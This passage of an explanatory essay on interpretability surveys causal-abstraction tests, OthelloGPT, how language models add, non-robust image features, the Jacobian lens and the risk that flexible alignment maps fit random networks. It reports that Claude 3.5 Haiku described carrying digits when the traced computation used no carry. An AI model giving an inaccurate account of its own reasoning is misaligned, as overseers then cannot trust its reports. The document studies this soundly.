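| Language | 57 (47) | 64 (58) | 57 (53) | 57 (55) | 70 (63) |
| Carry | 45 (35) | 58 (47) | 56 (37) | 55 (38) | 65 (54) |

DAS performs best in every row, as expected, because it learns much more from the labels. Autoencoder features do worse than plain neurons in every row at the best layer, although researchers built them to be better units than neurons. Mueller and colleagues found much the same in Gemma-2 2B.

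The position variable has the best support. DAS reached 93 percent for it on colour questions in Gemma and 100 percent in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. In Qwen, swapping everything at the best location scored 99 percent, so little besides the position affects the answer there. The colour task has only about 100 examples to learn from, but the science task, which has far more, gave 88 percent in Gemma and 84 percent in Llama.

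The scores for cities call for more caution, because a swap that did nothing would score about 50 percent. Half of the test prompts ask about the swapped attribute, which should change, and half ask about another attribute, which should stay the same. For example, if the base is Paris, the source is Tokyo, and the researcher swaps the continent, the network should place Paris in Asia but still give its country as France. Compared with 50 percent, the score of 83 percent for the continent is reasonable and the score of 64 percent for the country is weak.

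The carry variable had the weakest results. Gemma's results range from 35 to 44 percent at the best layer, which Mueller and colleagues describe as no better than chance. They see only faint signs of a carry in Llama. The test covers only sums that the network gets right, so an inability to add doesn't explain the weak results. The networks' results probably differ partly because Llama treats a number such as 47 as one token, while Gemma splits it into digits.

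This failed search doesn't rule out a carry. Mueller and colleagues searched at only two tokens, the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number, and they suggest that the networks may store the carry in a non-linear form. Repeating the search with non-linear maps raises other problems, described in a later section.

For the names task, Mueller and colleagues wrote the high-level model's two variables, position and name, by hand, but fitted the formula that turns them into an output to the behaviour of GPT-2 Small. The output is a number, the strength of the network's preference for "Mary" over "John", so the score is an average squared error and lower is better. DAS had errors of 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name, while swapping the whole outputs of the best attention heads gave 2.45 and 2.82. The two variables can be separated, though DAS improves only slightly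 on whole heads for the position.

Mueller and colleagues didn't tune any of the methods exhaustively, and they set up a public leaderboard with a private test set so that others could improve on these scores. The largest network in the track has 8 billion parameters, while the lookback study of belief tracking tested networks with up to 405 billion.

### Different models for different inputs

Many scores in the table are between 55 and 85 percent, perhaps because the networks follow each high-level model on only some inputs. The 2020 and 2021 studies looked for the largest set of inputs on which a high-level model never failed. That standard was too strict, because a single failed swap counted as a total failure. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) relaxes it and lets different high-level models cover different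 inputs.

Their main example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it does perfectly. They wrote seven models, each with one intermediate variable, which is either one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. The model with the sum of all three is trivial because it fits any network that gets the answer right, provided the subspace is large enough, so its fit doesn't show how the network computes the answer.

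Up to layer 4 of 12, DAS could find each number separately, but by layer 11 it could find only the total. In between, every model except the trivial one was partly right. X + Y scored higher than the other two-number sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y. The network did not switch from one state to the next at the same layer for all inputs.

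A combined model assigns each input to one of the simple models. For example, it might describe the network as adding X and Y first when X is at most 3, adding Y and Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6, and computing the total in one step when X is larger. For the input X = 2, Y = 5, Z = 4, the variable for X + Y would be 7, the variables of the other two models would be empty, and the answer would be 7 + 4 = 11.

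Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that it doesn't leave to the trivial model:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model ÷ all inputs)

In the example, X is above 6 for 400 of the 1,000 inputs, so the strength is 0.6. Faithfulness is the IIA. A researcher can always raise faithfulness by assigning more inputs to the trivial model, but this lowers the strength.

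To find a good assignment, the procedure goes as follows:

1. For each simple model, test the swaps between every pair of inputs, in both directions.
2. Choose the lowest acceptable IIA, such as 95 percent.
3. For each model, collect as many inputs as possible without letting the IIA among them fall below that level. Begin with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often.
4. Assign the largest of these sets to its model, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
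5. Give whatever remains to the trivial model.

At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than any single model when the required IIA was between 90 and 100 percent. In a second task, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate 64 short logical formulas, such as "not (X and not Y)". It could work out the bracket first and then apply the outer "not", or move the "not" inside by De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (X and Y)" into "(not X) or (not Y)". When the required IIA was 100 percent, single models covered at most about half of the inputs at layer 10. One combination covered 75 percent, and another, which included a variable from the De Morgan method, covered 88 percent.

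When the required IIA was 80 percent, every model for the logic task covered every input, including models that make different claims about what the network stores, so that threshold was too low to distinguish between them in this network. The figure may not apply to other tasks, which have different floors, but the result is a reason to treat a score of 80 percent as weak evidence for a model when nobody has tested a rival at the same location.

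The procedure for building a combined model assigns inputs to each simple model because that model works on them, and it checks swaps only between inputs in the same set. This produces a list of inputs for each model, but no rule for which inputs belong on it. A researcher might find a pattern in the list, such as that it contains all the inputs with a small X, and so learn when the network uses which method. Without a pattern, the combined model can't be used to predict what the network would do with an input that isn't on the list. Adding more simple models to the pool will also tend to raise the coverage, whether or not the network uses them.

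### Only intelligible candidates

People can understand every variable in these studies, because a person had to think of each one and write its mechanism. The evidence for B1 and B2, the two price comparisons and the position of the correct option is good enough to say that networks sometimes use variables that people can name. We can't estimate from it how often they do, because nobody tested any other kind of variable.

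The hand-written models that failed were as easy to understand as those that passed. Their variables included the mid-point and the carry, which are both taught in school.

Published results probably make hand-written models look more successful than they are. A failed search shows little, for the reasons given in the previous section, so a researcher who looks for a carry and doesn't find one has little to report. MIB is less open to this problem because it fixed the variables as part of a benchmark and reported the scores whatever they were. It also included the two sets of multiple-choice questions because interpretability researchers had studied them little or not at all. I give its mixed results more weight than the perfect scores from studies of a single task.

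A fairer comparison would include variables that mean nothing to people, which aren't hard to write. For the price task, a researcher could sort the combinations of bounds and price into two arbitrary groups, use group membership as a variable, and have the final mechanism combine it with the inputs to get the right answer. DAS could use the resulting labels like any others. If these arbitrary variables scored as well as the boundary comparisons on both old and new prompts, the success of the boundary comparisons would be little evidence about human concepts. It would be stronger evidence if the arbitrary variables stayed near their floor, though a few arbitrary groupings are a tiny sample of the variables that a network could use.

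Some of the intelligible variables that passed don't come from the way people do the task. Mueller and colleagues took the position variable, for example, from earlier experiments on language models. Someone answering the question about the brown box would look for the word "brown" and read off the letter beside it, without thinking of "brown" as the fourth option.

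## Do networks use variables that people did not expect or cannot name?

Few people would have guessed that a network finds an answer by its position in a list, but the idea takes only a sentence to explain. There may be other variables that people have no concept for yet. Such a concept might be easy to learn, take long practice, or be impossible for any person to learn. A researcher whose first guess has failed can't tell from the failure alone which of these cases applies.

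### Othello: whose disc is it?

In the board game Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, on lists of legal moves. They trained it to predict legal next moves without giving it the rules or a description of the board.

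The researchers then used probes to read the board from the network's activations, labelling each square as black, white or empty, as most people would. Linear probes did poorly, but a non-linear probe, which is itself a small network, recovered the board well, so OthelloGPT seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used probes that classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view.

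| What the probe reads | Type of probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| black, white or empty | linear | 75.0% |
| black, white or empty | non-linear | 98.7% |
| mine, yours or empty | linear | 99.6% |

Always guessing the likeliest state of a square at that point in the game gives about 62 percent.

The difference arises because the players alternate. A black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so its colour depends on who owns it and on whether the move number is odd or even. If the network stores ownership, the direction that corresponds to black on odd moves corresponds to white on even moves, and no single direction stands for black. A non-linear probe can compute the colour by combining ownership with the move number, so it was decoding a variable that the network had no need to compute. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points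 out that the rules for legal moves refer only to one's own pieces and the opponent's, and reports that the ownership probe works on a network with a single layer.

Accurate probes don't show that a network uses a variable, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. In 1,000 positions, they pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on a board with that square changed. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the push and 0.10 with it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The earlier method, which edited the activations by gradient descent through the non-linear probe, left an average of 0.12 errors.

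DAS would probably have failed in the same way as the linear colour probe if the high-level variable had been "this square is black". No rotation would have isolated that variable across odd and even moves, and the low score would have suggested that the network doesn't track the board. But the variable that works is at least as familiar, since Othello players think about "my discs" all the time.

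Nanda and colleagues also found a direction they had not expected, which represents whether a disc has just been flipped. Subtracting this direction from the activations for a flipped square reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. A person would update the previous board by turning over the captured discs, but the network can't do this for every move, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

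The ownership variables explain only part of the network's behavior. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Intervening on the ownership directions still worked in those positions, so they propose that several circuits operate in parallel. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses retrained models and different methods to address the separate question of whether this evidence amounts to a "world model".

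### Adding with angles

Modular addition wraps round, as the hours do on a clock: five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. A person writing a high-level model for this task would probably include a variable for the ordinary sum and another for whether to subtract 113. The trained network did something else:

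1. It turned each input, a and b, into the cosine and sine of an angle, w × a and w × b, for several values of w. Each w is 2πk ÷ 113 for some whole number k.
2. It combined them into the cosine and sine of w × (a + b), using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scored each possible answer c by cos(w × (a + b − c)) and added up the scores for the different values of w.

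The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. One value of w isn't enough in practice, because some wrong answers score too close to 1 to tell apart from the correct one. With k = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.998. With k = 40, the same answer scores −0.61, but some other wrong answers score close to 1. Only the correct answer scores 1 for every k.

Mathematicians call these waves Fourier components. Hardly anyone would think of using them to add whole numbers, but they are familiar from other uses, and a reader who remembers some trigonometry can follow the method.

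Knowing which variables a network uses isn't enough to know how it computes with them. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) recounts that Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some one-layer transformers solve modular addition with a different algorithm, which they called "Pizza". They called the algorithm described above "Clock".

### How language models add

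Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for similar variables in three general-purpose language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, while the models added two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the activations for a number lay roughly on what they call a generalized helix. One coordinate rises steadily with the number, and the others trace four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

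The table shows how 36 + 59 would work on the circles. Each entry is a fraction of a full turn, and whole turns are dropped from the sum.

| Numbers per turn | 36 | 59 | Sum | What follows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | it is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | it is 95, or close to it if the reading is imprecise |

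The small circles separate 95 from 94 and 96, which are close to it on the large circle, and the straight coordinate separates 95 from 195. This procedure needs no variable for the carry, because going past a full turn has the same effect as carrying.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activations with the fitted helix's values for the original number. They measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer, the real activations for the original number raised it by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21 using only nine functions of the number. The first nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

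The researchers also located parts of the calculation. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move both helices to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, which they suspect uses trigonometric identities. On three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so the networks probably store more about numbers than the helix captures.

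Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same networks, along with two Llama 3 models, and came to a different conclusion. They found that in the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to do arithmetic correctly. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, when Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and 158 gets the highest score because many of them raise its score slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

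Researchers listed patterns they saw in plots of individual neurons, then had a program check how well each important neuron matched each pattern. The program assigned 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one pattern. A match required a 60 percent overlap between the sums that activate a neuron and the sums that fit the pattern, so a neuron could match a pattern despite many exceptions.

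The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall with the two numbers and their sum, most often with the same periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that reads the circle of ten might respond to every sum ending in 5, and anyone looking at that neuron alone would call it a heuristic. The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons work together as one method or are separate rules whose outputs happen to agree. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods in use, and note that the helix for the sum has less effect in Llama than in the other networks.

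In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which show how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. One path estimates the sum while a parallel path computes its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

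So the model mentioned a carry when it described its method, but the method the researchers traced didn't include one. People often explain carrying in writing, and a model could learn to repeat those explanations without learning to add that way. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found also makes MIB's weak results for the carry less puzzling, because they found it in Llama-3.1 8B, one of the networks MIB tested. A network could still use both a helix and a carry, so finding the helix doesn't prove that the carry is absent.

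### Image features that people cannot see

Changing an image of a dog too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier call it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that such changes often work by altering patterns that help predict the correct label. They called these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change can reverse them.

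Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly, until a trained classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the changed image "cat", though it still looks like a dog to people.
4. Train a new classifier only on images made this way, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Yet when the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the classifier trained on it got 63.3 percent of the ordinary test images right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Chance is 10 percent, and training on the original data gives 95.3 percent.

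In a harder version, every image in a class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and do worse than chance. The new classifier still labeled 43.7 percent of ordinary images correctly, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for ordinary images.

Other researchers have disputed how general this is. Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial images that fool a classifier but teach a new one nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are errors of one network. Goh (2019) found that some visible features had leaked into the version with random labels, so the 43.7 percent result is better evidence than the 63.3 percent result. Ang Li and colleagues (2023) argued that non-robust features are of little use to networks trained by other methods. If so,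 these features may be closer to shortcuts than to real properties of dogs and cats.

The experiment shows that classifiers can use information that people don't see. It doesn't isolate a single variable or describe its mechanism. It also doesn't rule out that people could come to understand the patterns, just as they can measure ultraviolet light and learn what it does without seeing it.

### Teaching a machine's chess concepts to grandmasters

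AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts in AlphaZero's network that human players lack and teach them to people.

They looked for directions in the activations that separate the line of play AlphaZero prefers from worse alternatives in the same position. They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept counted as teachable if studying example positions helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves, and as novel if it fit AlphaZero's own games better than games between people.

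Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's choices for those positions, without a name for the concept or an explanation in words. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, by widely varying amounts.

With only four players, chance or practice with the format could explain part of the improvement. The filter for teachability also removed the concepts that the grandmasters would have been most likely to fail to learn, so their success is weak evidence about whether people could learn those concepts. And a player who finds more of AlphaZero's moves may have learned to recognise a type of position without being able to say what its examples have in common. Still, this is the most direct attempt so far to teach people a variable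 they apparently lacked, and it seems to have worked at least partly. Since the learners were among the best players in the world, the concepts may well be out of reach for nearly everyone else.

### Coining new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think people will often need new words for such concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, they treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines whose concepts differ. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to convey precise information.

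In one demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the activations those words produce, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. One new word let a user control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. People already have concepts of length and variety, so the demonstration shows that a person can teach a model a precise word for a human concept. Teaching a person a word for a machine's concept is harder. A name like "V17" makes a direction easier to refer to, but to understand it the person also needs examples of when the name applies and some idea of what follows when it does.

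### What a language model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of a model's internal representations the model can report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, computes a direction in the activations of Anthropic's Claude models for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to say that token, either immediately or later.

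The directions often reveal a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. The steps can also be the ones a person would write down. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

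The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part made up of a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the first part with the corresponding part for another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they replaced the remainder.

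The model doesn't need reportable representations for much of what it does. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

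The result was similar for line lengths. The model can continue a text and break the lines at about the right width, which requires some record of the line's character count. During this task the lens showed no numbers, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect where the line ended. When the researchers asked for the length directly, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same change turned the answer from 46 to 65.

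The length of a line is an ordinary concept, so people can easily understand some variables that the model isn't ready to report. The features outside the reportable part seem to be mostly of this kind, since Gurnee and colleagues found that syntax and low-level bookkeeping dominate them. The reverse may also occur, since a model's report can be fluent but wrong, as with the carry.

The lens is poorly suited to finding variables that have no name, because it describes every activation with words from the vocabulary. Even a named concept like "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't interpret the top words at some positions and layers. These readings may be noise, concepts that no single token names, or something meaningful that the researchers failed to recognise. The researchers haven't yet measured how common such readings are.

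### Alien concepts

A machine may have concepts that people lack, some of which people could learn with effort or a good explanation. The concepts that would worry interpretability researchers most are those that affect the machine's behaviour but that nobody can translate into human terms at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism implies that such concepts are absent or rare. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain "explanatory complexity class". In the weak version, they can understand most of its important behaviour. Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, as well as notes, tools and concise explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either version is true, and they leave others to define the complexity class.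 Until someone does, a defender of the strong version could answer any counterexample by placing it outside the class.

They compare the idea with universal computation, the result that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison gives the conjecture limited support, because working through a network's multiplications by hand is also a simulation and explains very little. The conjecture also requires that a short explanation exist, which universality doesn't guarantee.

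The weak version needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variance explained, but the results from the Jacobian lens count against this measure. A researcher who understood 90 percent of the variance in a concept's representation could have missed the few percent that determine the text the model produces about it.

None of the evidence in this section shows that a network uses a concept that people cannot understand. The Fourier components and the helix were unfamiliar ways to add, but people understood them soon after finding them. The chess concepts are the best evidence of variables that take expertise to learn. Non-robust features and the unreadable outputs of the lens remain unexplained, which could be because people can't understand them or because nobody has found the right description.

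Publication bias also limits this evidence, because papers usually report an effect that nobody can interpret only as a gap in the explanation, like the unknown payload in the belief-tracking study. The published successes would look much the same whether networks rarely or often used concepts unfamiliar to people.

Even a well-documented failure to learn a variable would be hard to interpret, because the teaching might be at fault. A more convincing test would start with a variable that has a large and regular effect on a network. People would train for weeks to predict its value on new inputs, using whatever examples and tools they wanted. If their accuracy levelled off far below what a short computer program could reach, the variable may well be one that people can use but not learn.

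## Can a model pass the test when the network does not use its variables?

To test a high-level model, a researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the model's variables. If she can choose any map, she may be able to make almost any model fit. Philosophers raised this worry about which computations rocks and walls perform, well before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks.

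### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states X, Y, X, Y. A rock's temperature and surroundings keep changing, so it never returns to exactly the same physical state. Over four minutes, it passes through four different states, r1 to r4. If we count r1 and r3 as X, and r2 and r4 as Y, the rock has also gone through X, Y, X, Y. John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him must contain some pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as the word processor WordStar.

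David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's translation covers only what the rock happened to do, and that a real implementation must also follow the automaton's rules in situations that never came up. He then noticed that this condition is still too weak, because an object with a clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton that takes no input. So he also required the automaton's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts must affect each other as the automaton's rules specify.

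Constructive abstraction includes both of Chalmers's requirements. It requires testing the network on swaps that never happen in a normal run, and it gives each variable its own group of neurons. But researchers usually re-describe the activations before they divide them into groups. The separate groups are then parts of the new description, and a cleverly chosen description could make them stand for almost anything.

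### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a model can pass the test even when the network does not use its variables. Suppose a network solves a task and meets four other conditions, and the alignment map can be any invertible function. Then for every algorithm that solves the task, there is a map under which every interchange intervention gives the counterfactual label, so by this test the network implements all of those algorithms at once.

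| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one | Each input needs its own number | Text and digital images |
| No layer gives two different inputs the same activations | Every layer must keep all the information about the input | Almost certainly in transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding; ReLU can break it |
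| From any layer, some activations lead to each possible output | Every swap needs activations that give the predicted answer | Usually, though some language models may be unable to produce a few tokens |
| The network has a neuron for each variable, in a suitable order, and a spare one in every layer | The algorithm has to fit inside the network | Most large networks and small algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Runs without a swap must already match the algorithm | Most networks that researchers study |

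To see how the proof works, suppose the equality task uses only triangles (1) and squares (0). It then has 16 possible inputs, and we can read each one as a binary number. The base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, which is 1110, or 14. The source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, which is 0111, or 7. Suppose also that a layer has three neurons and produces different activations for each input. The map turns those activations into three new numbers, one for B1, one for B2 and one spare, and sets all three to the number of the input. The base becomes (14, 14, 14) and the source becomes (7, 7, 7).

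The number for B1 now determines the whole input, including whether the first pair matches. Swapping it gives (7, 14, 14), a combination that no input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into activations, and the person building the map can choose which ones. The high-level model predicts "yes", because both pairs now count as different, so she picks unused activations that make the later layers answer "yes". Once she has done the same for all 4,080 mixed combinations of this kind, IIA is 100 percent.

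The network did not have to compare anything at this layer, because the map has a stored answer for every combination. The same method works for other models. In the re-carved circuit, swapping D1 does not change the answer, so the prediction for (7, 14, 14) is "no". She makes that model fit by mapping the combination to activations that give "no". The two models predict different answers for what looks like the same experiment, yet both pass because each map writes different activations into the network.

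In their full proof, Sutter and colleagues build such a map layer by layer. The construction works even for an infinite list of inputs, because there are always more possible activations than combinations to place.

The toy network from earlier sections violates the second assumption. Its first layer gives the same activations for a pair of triangles as for a pair of squares, so no map can recover the first object's identity from those activations.

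### Maps that fit untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps by gradient descent, as in DAS, but with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. A reversible network can bend and stretch the space of activations, and its output always determines its input. Adding layers makes the map more powerful.

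They first repeated the experiments on the equality task, using a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer. With rotations, the models containing B1 fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier layers, as in the original DAS study. With the non-linear map, the same models fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The earlier conclusion that the network has begun to merge its two comparisons in the deeper layers therefore depends on assuming that it stores them linearly.

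The researchers then tried an untrained network with random weights. At the first layer, the most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80 percent for the model with B1 and B2 in the best of five attempts. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the untrained network doesn't solve the task.

Only the model that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, including the non-linear ones. Further experiments suggested that the layers do contain the object's identity, but that the reversible network was too small to use it.

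The results on language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The hand-written algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers published copies of the models from many stages of training.

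With a non-linear map, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100 percent on randomly initialised models of every size. It also fitted trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though less well than the random ones. On the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores from the start of training, although the model begins to solve the task only at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers gave perfect scores only later in training.

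These scores came from test examples that the search had not used, so the maps had learned more than a list of training pairs. But IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. The maps had probably learned which activations go with which names, and how to make the network output those names. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and stress that the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

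### Allowing only rotations

The simplest reply is to forbid powerful maps. If the map is a rotation, an interchange intervention does the following:

new activations = base + the part of (source − base) that lies in the chosen subspace

Once the researcher has chosen a subspace, this formula determines the result of every swap. She can't send (7, 14, 14) wherever she likes, so she can't use the construction in the proof. On the largest Pythia model, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which is consistent with the scores measuring something about the network.

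The restriction is justified only to the extent that the linear representation hypothesis is true. Sutter and colleagues cite several findings against the hypothesis's strongest form, including work by Csordás and colleagues (2024) on recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. The circular codes for numbers and days of the week are less of a problem, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate a plane. But a rotation can't separate a variable whose direction changes with the value of another variable, as disc colour does in OthelloGPT.

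Researchers who suspect that a network stores a variable non-linearly thus face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss the variable, but a more powerful map may find it only because the map itself computes it. For example, the search for a carry in Gemma failed. If a reversible network now found one, we would have to ask whether Gemma or the reversible network had computed it.

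Researchers had the same argument about probes. A powerful probe can decode almost anything, partly because it can learn the task itself. Some proposed limiting what a probe could memorise, and others proposed reporting its complexity alongside its accuracy, but nobody found a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues expect the same difficulty with alignment maps. They lean towards the linear hypothesis for the Pythia results but say they can't justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

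### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation. On a minimal interventionist view, a map that gives perfect control over the network's answers is all that implementation requires, and we could even read the proof as a method for building such controls. But their example of the child and the arrows was meant to show that a true claim about implementation may explain little unless it helps us predict what happens with new inputs.

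Such predictions work only if the network itself connects new inputs to the old variables. It may do this on its own if B2 is a quantity it computes and uses, but there is no reason to expect this if B2 exists only because of an elaborate map. In the example with numbered inputs, an arrow has no number, so the map gives no prediction for it.

Trying new names in the Pythia experiment was a test of this sort, and the non-linear map failed it. Of the rotations that Wu and colleagues found in Alpaca and in a random network, only the one from Alpaca passed similar tests.

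We can require any kind of map to generalise to new inputs, because this requirement does not depend on the linear hypothesis. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which new inputs count. A map that works for new names may still fail for new sentence structures, and a variable that the network uses may fail on inputs that the network handles by a different method. A failure on new inputs is therefore stronger evidence against a map when the network still gets those inputs right.

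Geiger, Harding and Icard also consider allowing only "natural" parts of the network to serve as variables, or adding a separate theory of what the network's states represent. Either change would exclude some artificial maps but would go beyond interventionism. They expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

### Comparing with random networks

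In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. An interpretability method that returns a plausible explanation for a network with random weights has found a dead salmon. The proposed remedy is a hypothesis test:

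1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, such as IIA.
2. Randomise the network's weights and apply the same method again.
3. Repeat step 2 to get B random networks.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. If every random network scores 100 percent, as the Pythia models did with the non-linear map, p is 1 and the trained network's score provides no evidence.

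The published demonstrations use probes rather than interchange interventions. In one, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 random versions of the network. In another, probes identified each word's part of speech, and only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks.

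If a trained network scores no higher than a random one, the score is no evidence that training produced the information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the list of numbers that stands for each word at the input, and random layers preserve it. The trained network may well still use it.

Researchers can use other baselines for other questions, such as a network with a single block of layers randomised, or a copy of the network from early in training, before it could do the task. To test a claim about alignment maps, they should use the same kind of map and the same amount of searching for the random networks as for the trained one. Otherwise a difference in search effort could be mistaken for a difference between the networks.

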